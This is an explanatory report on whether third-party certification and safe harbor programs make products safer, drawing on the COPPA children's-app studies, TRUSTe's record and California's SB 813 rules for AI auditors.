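# Do industry certification and safe harbor programs improve AI product safety?

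## How certification and safe harbors work, and when a seal tells you anything

Certification is a statement by a third party, the certifier, that a product, process or firm meets a stated standard. A seal is the public mark that a certified firm may display. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the American practice to the nineteenth century. The Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848, and in 1894 a board of fire underwriters founded the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. Buyers rely on certifiers because they cannot check most safety properties themselves. For example, a parent cannot see where a talking toy sends a child's voice, and a patient cannot tell how often a piece of diagnostic software misses a tumor.

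Under a safe harbor program, a firm that follows approved private rules is protected from legal enforcement or faces a lighter form of it. US law has long had such a program for children's privacy online. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, under which a state agency will designate expert private auditors of AI systems, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Earlier drafts of the law included a safe harbor. Private bodies may have technical staff and flexibility that a government office lacks, but a body that depends on fees from the firms it assesses may go easy on them, so much depends on how a program is designed.

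### The parts of a scheme

Every certification scheme starts from a standard. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, while a design standard prescribes its metal and diameter. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave manufacturers free to innovate. They also warn that a standard can miss the danger. For example, a standard for a coffee pot's cord is not enough to give confidence that the pot is electrically safe, because it leaves out the heating element. A certifier could apply that standard honestly, and buyers would still learn little from the seal about the risk of a shock.

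An international body, a government, a trade association or the certifier itself may write the standard. Under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), for example, private programs draft their own guidelines and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves them.

The next step is an examination, and schemes differ greatly in what they examine. Product certification often includes laboratory tests of how the product behaves. In management-system certification, auditors check that a firm's documented policies and procedures meet a standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security, and that the firm follows them. These audits may not examine the product at all. Some reviews cover little beyond the documents. Less thorough examinations leave more room for box-ticking, which means meeting a standard's documentary requirements without reducing the risk it addresses.

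The timing of checks also matters. Carnahan and Phelps use "surveillance" for the repeated checks that keep a certificate valid after it is issued. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private certifiers of radio transmitters to obtain samples from suppliers or the marketplace, assess them again and report the results every year. A yearly check suits a radio better than an AI product, because the AI product's supplier can replace the underlying model overnight.

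Most schemes in this field use a client-paid certifier, meaning one paid by the firms it assesses. Bond issuers likewise choose and pay their rating agencies, which, as Dranove and Jin explain, may tempt an agency to be generous in order to win the next job. According to the text of California's law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may take payment at market rates from the party it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rule bars payment for a pass but doesn't remove the incentive to win repeat business. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, calls website certifiers "captured" simply because their clients pay them. In the fuller sense, capture means that a certifier or regulator comes to serve the firms it should be checking. Client payment creates pressure to do so but doesn't prove that it has happened. An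 experiment with auditors in India later tested how strong that pressure is.

Finally, someone must be able to revoke the certificate. That is usually the certifier, which loses a renewal fee each time it does. Many schemes therefore add oversight of the certifier. An accreditation body may assess its competence, or a public authority may have the power to shut down the program. The FTC can revoke its approval of a COPPA program, and California's agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO on grounds including conflicts of interest and material misrepresentations.

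### Three grades of legal relief

The strongest relief is deemed compliance, in which the law treats a certified firm as meeting the legal requirements themselves. The standard example is COPPA, where Congress required this relief by statute (OpenJurist's *15 USC 6503*). The current rule, in eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, applies it to any operator of a website or online service that complies with guidelines the FTC has approved. Under the rule, protection therefore depends on following the guidelines, not on holding the seal. In practice, the program does most of the checking. PRIVO's *What is a COPPA Safe Harbor and why work with one*, a certifier's pitch to prospective clients, promises that members will in most circumstances face the program's own review and discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation.

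A defense in court gives weaker protection, since the firm can still face a lawsuit. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified AI developers an affirmative defense against claims of personal injury or property damage, except where the harm came from intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An affirmative defense can defeat a claim even when the plaintiff proves the injury. Another version, summarized by the bill tracker Plural Policy, offered a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the court would assume the developer had been careful until the plaintiff showed otherwise.

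The law that California finally passed offers only the weakest form of safe harbor, which allows an audit as evidence. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a judge or jury can consider it and then disregard it.

These grades of legal relief determine who bears the loss when a certifier makes a mistake. If an audit counts only as evidence, a court can look behind a careless certificate and the firm may still have to pay. Under deemed compliance, the same certificate may prevent the regulator from acting at all, leaving the loss with whoever the product harmed. Strong relief also attracts the wrong applicants for a safety seal, because it is worth most to firms that expect legal trouble.

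### When a seal is informative

A seal is informative if safe products are more likely to have it than unsafe ones. In symbols, P(seal | safe) > P(seal | unsafe), where P(seal | safe) is the probability that a safe product has the seal. Edelman derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

Suppose a buyer starts with a belief P(safe) that a product is safe and then sees the seal. Bayes' rule gives the revised belief:

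P(safe | seal) = P(seal | safe) × P(safe) / P(seal)

The seal should raise the buyer's confidence only if the left-hand side exceeds P(safe). Dividing both sides by P(safe) turns that requirement into P(seal | safe) > P(seal). In words, safe products must get the seal more often than products in general do. But products in general are a mixture of safe and unsafe ones:

P(seal) = P(seal | safe) × P(safe) + P(seal | unsafe) × P(unsafe)

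This is a weighted average of the two certification rates, so the rate for safe products can be above it only if the rate for unsafe products is below it, which is the condition for an informative seal. Edelman also proves an equivalent condition that is easier to check against data. A seal is informative exactly when P(safe | seal) > P(safe | no seal), meaning that certified products are safe more often than uncertified ones.

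The condition only guarantees that confidence should move in the right direction. How far it moves depends on the gap between the two rates. Suppose 800 of 1,000 products are safe, so a buyer who knows nothing else should be 80% confident that any one of them is safe. A lax certifier passes 95% of the safe products that apply and 90% of the unsafe ones. A strict certifier also passes 95% of the safe products, but only 20% of the unsafe ones.

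| Certifier | Who applies | Safe products with seal | Unsafe products with seal | Sealed products that are safe | Unsealed products that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | Everyone | 760 | 180 | 81% | 67% |
| Strict | Everyone | 760 | 40 | 95% | 20% |
| Lax | 20% of safe, 40% of unsafe | 152 | 72 | 68% | 84% |
| Strict | 20% of safe, 40% of unsafe | 152 | 16 | 90% | 78% |

When everyone applies, the lax seal is nearly useless in practice because it raises confidence that a product is safe only from 80% to about 81%. The strict seal raises it to 95%. Both certifiers treat safe products identically, so the whole difference comes from how often they reject unsafe ones. Buyers should therefore be wary of a certifier that has hardly ever refused or withdrawn a certificate, unless there is good reason to think its applicants' products were already safe.

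The third row shows adverse selection, in which less trustworthy firms seek and obtain the seal more often than trustworthy ones. Only 19% of safe products carry the lax seal (20% apply × 95% pass), against 36% of unsafe ones (40% apply × 90% pass). The condition fails, so a buyer who sees the seal should become less confident that the product is safe, at about 68%. This happens without any cheating. The certifier still passes safe applicants slightly more often than unsafe ones, but unsafe products are twice as likely to apply, which outweighs that difference. A strict certifier's seal is still informative with the same applicants.

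### Selection and improvement

If certified products turn out to be safer, there are two possible reasons. Safer firms may be more likely to seek and obtain certification (a selection effect), or certification may have caused firms to improve their products (an improvement effect). Selection alone is enough for a buyer choosing between two products, because the seal still indicates the safer one. A legislator who wants fewer injuries needs more than selection, which doesn't make any product safer, though it may shift sales toward the safer ones. Certification can also improve products even when the seal marks the less safe ones, as when the worst firms in a market join a scheme and improve somewhat.

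Comparing certified with uncertified products shows whether a seal is informative, but not whether the program made products safer or attracted ones that were already safer. Edelman compared websites this way and found that those with one well-known seal were less trustworthy than those without it. Before-and-after data are better evidence of improvement because they compare each firm with its own past. But a firm may apply when it is already cleaning up, or its whole industry may be getting safer, so the data also need a comparison group of similar firms that did not join.

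*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of US manufacturing facilities, found that ISO 14001, a certified standard for environmental management, both attracted companies whose environmental performance was already better and led to further improvement after they adopted it. Earlier evaluations of voluntary programs without independent verification had not found such favorable results, which suggests that verification matters. The size and statistical significance of the results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance, so the study is better evidence that adopting the standard can improve performance than of how much it does.

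A randomized trial removes selection bias because chance decides who enters the program. *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care* (King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 237 private and faith-based health facilities in Tanzania. All received an initial assessment against the standards of SafeCare, a program that certifies clinics through five successive quality levels. Half then also received an improvement plan, mentoring, training and access to loans. At least 18 months later, these facilities scored 4.4 percentage points higher on the SafeCare standards than the others.

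The researchers also measured care directly and found that it had not improved along with the score. Fieldworkers watched consultations for infection control, and actors visited the clinics posing as patients with set symptoms. Staff took the correct infection precaution 56.9% of the time in supported facilities and 54.7% in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Supported facilities treated 27.0% of the actors correctly, compared with 29.2% in the others.

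Box-ticking would produce this pattern, though King and colleagues also suggest that the support may have been too light and that a clinic's structures may be only weakly linked to what its clinicians do. The scores came from program staff, who by then knew which clinics they had helped, while the fieldworkers did not know. Because both groups went through the first assessment, the trial cannot show what assessment alone achieves. Still, a study that relied on the certifier's own score would have reported a success.

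### Why a weak seal can survive

Edelman gives two reasons why a worthless seal may survive, even though in theory buyers should learn to ignore it and firms should then stop paying for it. First, some buyers may learn slowly and judge a seal by the firms that held it in the past. A certifier that starts with reputable members builds trust, and less reputable firms can then benefit from that trust for years. If this is right, the average quality of certified firms should fall over time. Second, other buyers may be naive and never learn. Firms can then profit from buying the seal as long as there are enough of these buyers relative to its cost.

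Legal relief is another reason for firms to seek certification, since a certificate that keeps inspectors away is useful even if no customer ever looks at it. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, for example, a "clean" certificate in effect lets a firm delay inspections and potential fines (Vidovic and Khanna 2011). Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 program, a voluntary pollution-reduction program run by US regulators, and found evidence that firms joined partly because they expected relaxed scrutiny. They also found that the program reduced pollution, so legal relief can lead to real improvement if the regulator gets something in return. But it removes market discipline, because demand for the certificate no longer depends on whether customers believe it.

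Certifiers can profit from revealing little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that can learn a product's quality and decide how much to tell buyers. In a class of such markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

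In a simple example, three sellers have products worth $20, $60 and $100 to buyers, who assume that any product without a seal is worth $20. If the certifier gives the same seal to everyone who pays, a sealed product sells for the average value, $60. Each seller will therefore pay up to $40 for the seal, and the certifier collects $120. If the certifier published exact values instead, the seller of the $20 product would pay nothing, and no single fee would bring in more than $80. The uninformative seal earns more because even the seller of the best product has to buy it, or buyers will assume the product is the worst. Safe and unsafe products get this seal equally often, so by the Bayes condition it carries no information about safety.

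The result is a benchmark that assumes quality is fixed and sellers know their own, and these assumptions fail in real markets. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models sellers who choose their quality. The certifier raises quality in that model, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models sellers who do not know their quality in advance. The profit-seeking certifier then offers a precise test at a high fee, only some sellers buy it, and those with bad results can keep them private. A regulator who wanted buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise test that more sellers take. A plain pass-or-fail seal is therefore not in itself a sign of a weak certifier.

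Competition among certifiers may not make ratings more informative. Lizzeri shows that it can lead to full disclosure, but Dranove and Jin review later models in which firms shop around for the most favorable rating and publish only that one. Published ratings can then be too high even if every certifier is unbiased. Certifiers can also benefit from a reputation for leniency. A garage that inspects cars for smog may gain customers by becoming known for easy passes, so many local motor vehicle departments test their smog inspectors anonymously.

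## Children's apps certified under the US privacy law COPPA

Under the COPPA safe harbor, a company that makes a children's app can seek deemed compliance through any private program the FTC has approved, so several certifiers compete for the same clients. In 2018 computer scientists recorded the data that certified apps sent out, providing direct evidence on whether those apps protected children's data better than others did.

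### What COPPA requires

Congress passed COPPA in 1998. It covers websites, apps and other online services directed at children under 13, and other services whose operators know they are collecting data from such children. According to *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018), an operator's main duties are to post a privacy policy, notify parents directly and obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting, using or disclosing a child's personal information. A parent can consent through a signed form, a payment system or a phone call, for example.

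Personal information includes email addresses, phone numbers, recordings of a child's voice or image, and any location precise enough to identify a street. Since 2013 it has also included persistent identifiers. These are codes, such as a phone's serial number, that let a company recognize the same device over time and across different apps. Egelman (2021), in *Testimony of Serge Egelman, Ph.D*, compares them to license plates. Someone who records plates at many places can reconstruct each car's movements, and an advertising company can do the same with a child's use of apps. (Serge Egelman is a co-author of the 2018 study and is not the Edelman who studied website seals.)

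An operator may collect persistent identifiers without consent to support its "internal operations", such as finding faults or choosing ads to match the content of the app. This exception doesn't cover profiling a child to target ads. Violations are hard to prove because outsiders can see an identifier leave the phone but not what the recipient does with it. Operators must also take reasonable steps to keep children's data secure.

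All of these duties concern data, so a COPPA seal is no evidence that a game's content suits children or that AI toys such as Miko's and Curio's hold safe conversations.

### From approval to discipline

The FTC must invite public comment on a program's draft guidelines and decide on them within 180 days. *Foghorn Whistle Blows* lists three conditions for approval. Its publisher, BBB National Programs, runs the oldest of these programs, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU).

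- The guidelines must protect children at least as well, in substance, as the FTC's own rule.
- The program must independently assess each member every year, covering its policies, its practices and what it tells the public.
- The program must discipline members that break the guidelines.

The FTC can press for changes before it approves a program. When kidSAFE applied, some commenters doubted it could make its members comply, so kidSAFE modified its program, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program*.

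The FTC oversees approved programs mainly through paperwork. Each program files an annual report with a combined summary of its assessments of members and a description of any disciplinary action and the consent methods it has approved. It must keep consumer complaints, disciplinary records and the individual assessments for three years and hand them over if the FTC asks. The assessments are the weak point. Egelman (2023) points out in *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement by Examining 20+ Years of COPPA* that the FTC evaluates each program's guidelines, but there is no standard procedure for checking whether members follow them.

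Programs heavily promote the legal relief. BBB National Programs' *CARU Safe Harbor Program and Requirements* describes compliant members as "essentially insulated from FTC enforcement action". kidSAFE's *FTC Approved COPPA Safe Harbor* promises certified products "deemed compliance" status, though a seal alone does not confer it. *CARU COPPA Safe Harbor Program*, a BBB National Programs sales page, makes the strongest claim, that "only a COPPA Safe Harbor seal can ensure" that companies' products comply.

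In March 2018 there were seven COPPA safe harbor programs: CARU, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), iKeepSafe, kidSAFE, PRIVO, TRUSTe and Aristotle's Integrity program. The FTC has acted against both TRUSTe and Aristotle. Aristotle has since left the list, leaving six programs, the number given in the FTC's *Supplemental Supporting Statement for Final Rule Amendments* (2025).

Few companies appear to have joined COPPA's safe harbor programs. TRUSTe's chief executive disclosed in 2017 that it had certified only 20 companies under COPPA, while FTC staff now estimate that about 6,140 operators are subject to the rule. Weak enforcement may be one reason. The FTC has brought an average of about two COPPA cases a year, so a company that breaks the rule is unlikely to face one even if it hasn't joined a program.

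### How the researchers tested the apps

Starting in late 2016, the researchers downloaded free Android apps from Designed for Families, the children's section of Google's Play Store. To list an app there, developers had to affirm that it complied with COPPA. The final sample contained 5,855 apps.

Each app ran for ten minutes on a phone with a modified version of Android, which logged every attempt to read protected data such as the phone's location. A second tool captured all the internet traffic leaving the phone. The researchers installed their own security certificate on the phone so the tool could read most encrypted traffic too. They then searched the traffic for the phone's serial number, email address, location and other known details.

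They also looked for disguised versions of these details. For example, the advertising company StartApp scrambled location data with a simple cipher, and the researchers had to work out its key to recognize the coordinates.

In the main test, a standard Android tool called the Monkey tapped and swiped at random in place of a human user, which let the team test about 1,000 apps a day on eight phones. The method also tested consent, because if random taps were enough to make an app send a child's location, the app had not obtained verifiable consent from a parent. Of the apps that sent personal information, all but 13% sent some before the Monkey began.

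In a trial on 401 apps, the Monkey failed to trigger 34% of the data flows, compared with 20% for a human tester. The results are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how much data the apps sent.

Reyes and colleagues reported these problems across the full sample:

- 4.8% of apps sent location or contact details without consent.
- 40.0% sent personal information without TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic.
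- 18.8% sent persistent identifiers to companies whose own terms banned the use of their software in children's apps.
- 39.0% sent Google's advertising ID together with another persistent identifier. A user can reset the advertising ID to avoid tracking, but the second identifier lets the recipient link the old ID to the new one.

Overall, about 57% of the apps potentially violated COPPA. The researchers said "potentially" because the law has exceptions that recorded traffic cannot rule out. The evidence is strongest for location data, because collecting it always requires a parent's consent. It is weaker for the banned software, because breaking a supplier's terms is not in itself a breach of COPPA.

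### Certified apps compared with the rest

Only kidSAFE and CARU published lists of what they had certified. For the other programs, the researchers searched the web for seals, privacy policies that mentioned a program, and the verification pages that seals link to. They found 237 certified apps.

| Behavior | Certified apps (237) | Full sample (5,855) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact details | 10.1% | 4.8% |
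| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent an email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Sent the name or address of the Wi-Fi router | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Sent identifiers to companies that ban children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| Sent personal information unencrypted | 32.5% | 40.0% |

The certified apps did somewhat better on encryption, about the same on GPS coordinates and email addresses, and worse on the other measures. Under the condition for an informative seal, a parent who saw a seal should have become slightly more confident in the app's encryption and less confident in its handling of location and contact details. Reyes and colleagues concluded that the certified apps were "not appreciably better" and might be worse.

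The figure for banned software may exaggerate the gap. Of the 78 certified apps involved, 29 sent identifiers to Crashlytics, a crash-reporting service. Finding faults counts as an internal operation, so some of these transfers may have been lawful. But 31 apps sent identifiers to MoPub, an advertising company whose privacy policy said it might use data to infer users' interests and show them ads.

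The averages also conceal large differences between the programs:

| Program | Apps tested | Sent location or contact details | Sent data unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARU | 66 | 1 (1.5%) | 25 (37.9%) |
| PRIVO | 57 | 7 (12.3%) | 23 (40.4%) |
| ESRB | 43 | 1 (2.3%) | 12 (27.9%) |
| kidSAFE | 42 | 4 (9.5%) | 6 (14.3%) |
| TRUSTe | 24 | 10 (41.7%) | 11 (45.8%) |
| iKeepSafe | 4 | 1 (25.0%) | 0 |
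| Integrity | 1 | 0 | 0 |

TRUSTe had a tenth of the certified apps but accounted for 10 of the 24 that sent location or contact details. Without TRUSTe, the rate for certified apps falls from 10.1% to 6.6%, which is close enough to 4.8% that chance could explain the difference. CARU and ESRB together had 2 such apps out of 109, or 1.8%. kidSAFE's apps were much more likely to encrypt their data than apps in the full sample.

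This is the study's best evidence in the programs' favor, and it suggests that "certified under COPPA" was too broad a category to be very informative for parents. The evidence is still thin because one developer's apps often share code, which means a single company's habits can shift a program's whole score. For example, TRUSTe's 24 apps came from seven companies.

### How a certifier could miss the problem

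Many of the potential violations came from code that the app's developer had not written. Developers save time by adding software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components that show ads, count users or process payments. An advertising SDK may collect data from the phone and send it straight to the company that made the SDK.

Many SDKs have a setting for children's apps that limits how the recipient may use the data, but developers seldom turned it on. Of the 1,280 apps that used Facebook's SDK, only 75 consistently sent Facebook a signal that they were for children. Another 342 signaled that they were not, 836 sent no signal, and 27 were inconsistent.

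Reyes and colleagues suspected that many violations were unintentional. Some advertising systems choose the recipients of data while the app is running, so the developer may not know who receives it. In later surveys and interviews described in Egelman's 2023 essay, many developers also wrongly believed that Apple and Google checked their apps for legal compliance.

In his testimony, Egelman judged from the certification programs' public documents that they relied mainly on developers' own reports and not on tests of the apps. If so, an honest developer could give a wrong answer and a well-meaning certifier could approve the app. Finny, an app that the researchers linked to PRIVO, sent location data to a company that its privacy policy did not mention. Ten minutes of recorded traffic revealed this, but a certifier that read only the policy would have missed it.

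### Objections to the study

After the study came out, many of the programs said they had not certified the apps in question. Egelman told the Senate that the programs and the developers had displayed each other's names and logos on their websites. He argued that if a team with several PhDs and a lawyer could not tell which apps were certified, an average parent could not either.

That is a good answer for a parent, who can only go by the seals on display, but a weaker one for judging the certifiers' work, because a program isn't responsible for an app it never assessed. The study doesn't show how many of the 237 matches were wrong.

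Some developers objected that they had not aimed their apps at children. AppCensus' *Our children's apps aren't directed at children* replies that COPPA applies even if children are only one of an app's audiences. It adds that the developers had told Google, under contract, that their apps were for children.

Egelman co-founded AppCensus, a company that builds tools for analyzing how apps handle data, so he has a commercial interest in his recommendation that programs certify apps only after independent technical tests. That calls for caution about the recommendation, but less about the measurements, because the team published its methods and put its results for individual apps online. A program could have run the same apps and reported any differences in traffic.

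A larger problem is that the study cannot separate the effect of certification from differences in which apps get certified, because it tested each app only after the developer had joined a program. Certified apps may have come from larger companies that used more advertising software, so a program could have improved them and still left them no better than average. The sample included only free Android apps, which often depend on ads, so paid apps may behave differently. Some developers may also have updated an app after its last assessment.

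The test may have been biased in the programs' favor. The Monkey was unlikely to get past a login screen or a parental gate, a task meant to keep young children out of part of an app. If certified apps used these barriers more often than other apps, the test would have recorded less of their traffic and made them look better than they were.

Reyes and colleagues claimed more than their data support when they wrote that industry self-regulation "appears to be ineffective". The comparison gives parents little reason to trust the seals as a group, but it cannot show that the programs had no effect on their members.

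Tests of finished apps leave out the problems a certifier has already found and fixed, so a certifier could reasonably ask to be judged by those too. The public has no good way to check how many there were, because the annual reports go to the FTC under confidentiality protections, and the older rule required only a combined summary of the assessments. Even a full count of fixes would not be enough, because a program with careless members could fix hundreds of problems and miss hundreds more. A fair test would also need the number of problems left after certification, which the 2018 study estimated.

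### Google's rules and the fall in violations

Children's apps improved greatly between 2018 and 2023. Alomar, Reardon and colleagues, in *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance*, tested 7,377 of them in 2023 with similar methods. The share that sent Google's advertising ID had fallen from 59% to 8.8%, the share that sent location coordinates from 3% to 0.1%, and the share that sent personal information unencrypted from 40% to less than 1%.

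The researchers link these changes to Google's policies. Google had banned children's apps from collecting the advertising ID or location data, and limited apps made mainly for children to approved advertising SDKs. These rules applied to every children's app in the store, whereas a safe harbor program can discipline only its members. Google can also remove an app, and Egelman's essay cites research showing that developers worry much more about removal than about regulators.

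The study is not a controlled experiment. The FTC also brought cases in these years, Android changed, and only about half of the apps in the 2023 sample carried the badge of Google's families program. But the improvement was so large and widespread that programs with few members could hardly have caused most of it.

The 2023 data also suggest that a badge can be informative. About 4% of the apps with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge sent personal data such as advertising IDs, compared with about 13% of the other apps, calculated from the study's totals. The difference may be due entirely to selection, for instance if the badge tends to go to educational apps with few ads, but the badge could still have helped a parent choose.

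### The 2025 rule changes

In his 2021 testimony, Egelman proposed that programs certify an app only after an independent technical test, that the FTC set standards for those tests, and that each program publish a list of the apps and versions it has certified.

The FTC's 2025 amendments adopt most of the third proposal. Each program must publish a list of its current members and their certified websites and services, and update it every six months. FTC staff estimate that this takes a program about ten hours a year. The amended rule is in effect and its compliance deadline has passed, according to PRIVO's *COPPA Safe Harbor Program*.

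Each program's annual report to the FTC must now also include copies of consumer complaints about members' violations, an account of how the program decides which members to discipline, and a description of its business model, including any other services it sells. The description could reveal whether a certifier also earns money by advising the companies it assesses. Every three years, each program must explain the technology and methods it uses to assess members. This lets the FTC ask whether a program tests apps or only reads documents, but the requirement does not set the common testing standard that Egelman wanted.

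The lists make a much better study possible because researchers no longer need to guess which apps are certified. They can compare each certified app with uncertified apps of similar type, age and popularity. Because the lists change every six months, researchers could also test apps before and after their developers join a program to see whether joining improves the apps. The lists will not include applicants that a program rejected, so researchers cannot use them to judge how strict its screening is.

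Publishing names does little to change who wants to join. Egelman asked the senators why a company that already complies with the law would pay for protection from its enforcement. In his essay, he proposes letting individuals sue over privacy violations and shielding certified companies from those suits. Careful companies would then have a reason to join, since they can be sued too, but careless companies would have a stronger one, so the plan would depend on strict audits.

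Egelman therefore proposes that the FTC set open technical standards and act against deficient programs. Companies in those programs could then lose their safe harbor protection. This would make choosing a lenient certifier a legal risk, whereas now it may be the easiest way to get a seal.

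## Two certifiers the FTC acted against: TRUSTe and Aristotle

The FTC has acted against two of the private certifiers it approved under COPPA. TRUSTe, one of the best-known privacy certifiers on the web, agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000 over allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it promised. Aristotle, a much smaller certifier, left the program in 2021 after FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. New York State also acted against TRUSTe, over trackers on children's websites. TRUSTe's history is especially useful because, years before any regulator acted, Edelman had measured how trustworthy its certified websites were.

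### TRUSTe's growth and what its seal promised

Lori Fena of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the entrepreneur Charles Jennings founded TRUSTe as a non-profit in 1997. A website that disclosed how it used personal information and paid a licensing fee could display TRUSTe's seal. According to Edelman, the companies that first backed TRUSTe did so partly because they preferred private certification to the privacy regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private certifiers as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

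Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy* (2011) describes how TRUSTe became a for-profit company. Its licensing revenue grew from $1 million in 2001 to $5 million in 2006, but staff did the work by hand and it never had enough money for a serious engineering team. Fran Maier, who ran TRUSTe, wanted to raise venture capital and had to threaten to resign before the board agreed. TRUSTe converted in July 2008, with $10 million from investors.

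By 2011 TRUSTe had 4,500 paying customers, up from 1,800 two years earlier. Of its 95 employees, 20 worked in support and operations and 35 in sales, up from four. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, told Xconomy that customers tend to buy more from a company once it displays the seal.

TRUSTe advertised its seal as "recognized globally by consumers, businesses, and regulators as demonstrating privacy best practices", according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015). TRUSTe sold separate seals for websites, children's services, apps, cloud services and more. The published requirements for most of these seals, including the children's seal, stated that TRUSTe would recertify each client every year. But Edelman found that TRUSTe's legal terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

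### Edelman's test of certified websites

To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used 2006 data from SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites for safety. Its software visited sites automatically, entered a different email address in every form it found, and then counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs sites offered, installed each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. SiteAdvisor also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

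Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper. This is a reason for caution, since a finding that seals fail could help a company selling a rival way to judge websites. But SiteAdvisor's software produced the ratings and the certifiers published their own member lists, so he had little room to adjust the results by hand.

The study covered about half a million of the web's most popular sites. It examined TRUSTe's seal and the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a Better Business Bureau program.

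| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, so the seal did not meet the condition for being informative. Still, 94.6% of the sites with the seal passed SiteAdvisor's tests, and seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's confidence in a site by only about three percentage points.

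Edelman then considered other explanations. Popular sites might be both safer and more likely to have a seal, and commercial sites might differ from charities. After Edelman adjusted for traffic and type of address (.com, .org or other), certified sites were still less trustworthy. A more serious concern was that TRUSTe's members ran complex sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms. The association was about a third weaker but still statistically significant, so complexity explains only part of the gap.

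These adjustments don't account for a site's type of business. A site that makes its money by collecting email addresses needs a privacy seal more than a newspaper does. That could cause adverse selection, but it also means that a visitor who already recognized a "free gift" site as a way to collect email addresses would have learned less from the seal than the averages suggest. The website seal also gave no protection under COPPA, for which TRUSTe had a separate seal. Less trustworthy sites therefore had reason to seek certification even without that legal protection, presumably because customers trusted the seal.

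### Decline over time

Edelman also used old membership lists from the Internet Archive to test whether the quality of TRUSTe's members fell over time, as it should if buyers are slow to learn what a seal is worth. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure. The share was 1.8% in January 2000, 2.6% in January 2002 and 3.4% in January 2006, when TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites. (The last figure is lower than 5.4% because it covers all members, including those outside the sample of popular sites.)

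The trend fits the prediction, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in 1998 or 2002, so he applied the current ratings to the old membership lists. A rogue site that had closed by 2006 could no longer fail a test, which may make the early membership look better than it was.

### Why BBBOnLine did better

BBBOnLine's result is encouraging but is based on few sites. If its 287 members had failed at the same rate as other sites, about seven would have failed, and three did. Chance could explain that difference, and Edelman's estimates for the seal are not statistically significant. For complex sites, the paper's text describes a favorable result but its table shows a negative number, probably a misprint. The data give good reason to think BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem, but only weak evidence that sites with its seal were better than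 other sites.

Industry sources told Edelman that BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did. An applicant to BBBOnLine had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Both certifiers charged the firms they certified, up to $7,000 a year at BBBOnLine and $7,999 at TRUSTe, so charging clients cannot by itself explain why TRUSTe did worse.

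BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal program did not grow. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau also offered a reliability seal, which had about 50,000 members, and it examined each of them less closely. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than privacy seal holders.

### Complaints, revocations and TRUSTe's reply

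TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years, according to a company fact sheet that Edelman cites. It had received 3,416 complaints from users since January 2003 and, by Edelman's reading of its published reports, concluded that none required a member to change anything. Many complaints to such a service may be trivial or misdirected, but it is hard to believe that none had merit when TRUSTe's members included MaxMoolah, a "free gift" site that led to 485 emails a week for a single test address.

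TRUSTe (2006) replied on its blog in September 2006, after Edelman had made the findings public. It wrote that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and said that as a certifier it would err on the side of rating companies trustworthy.

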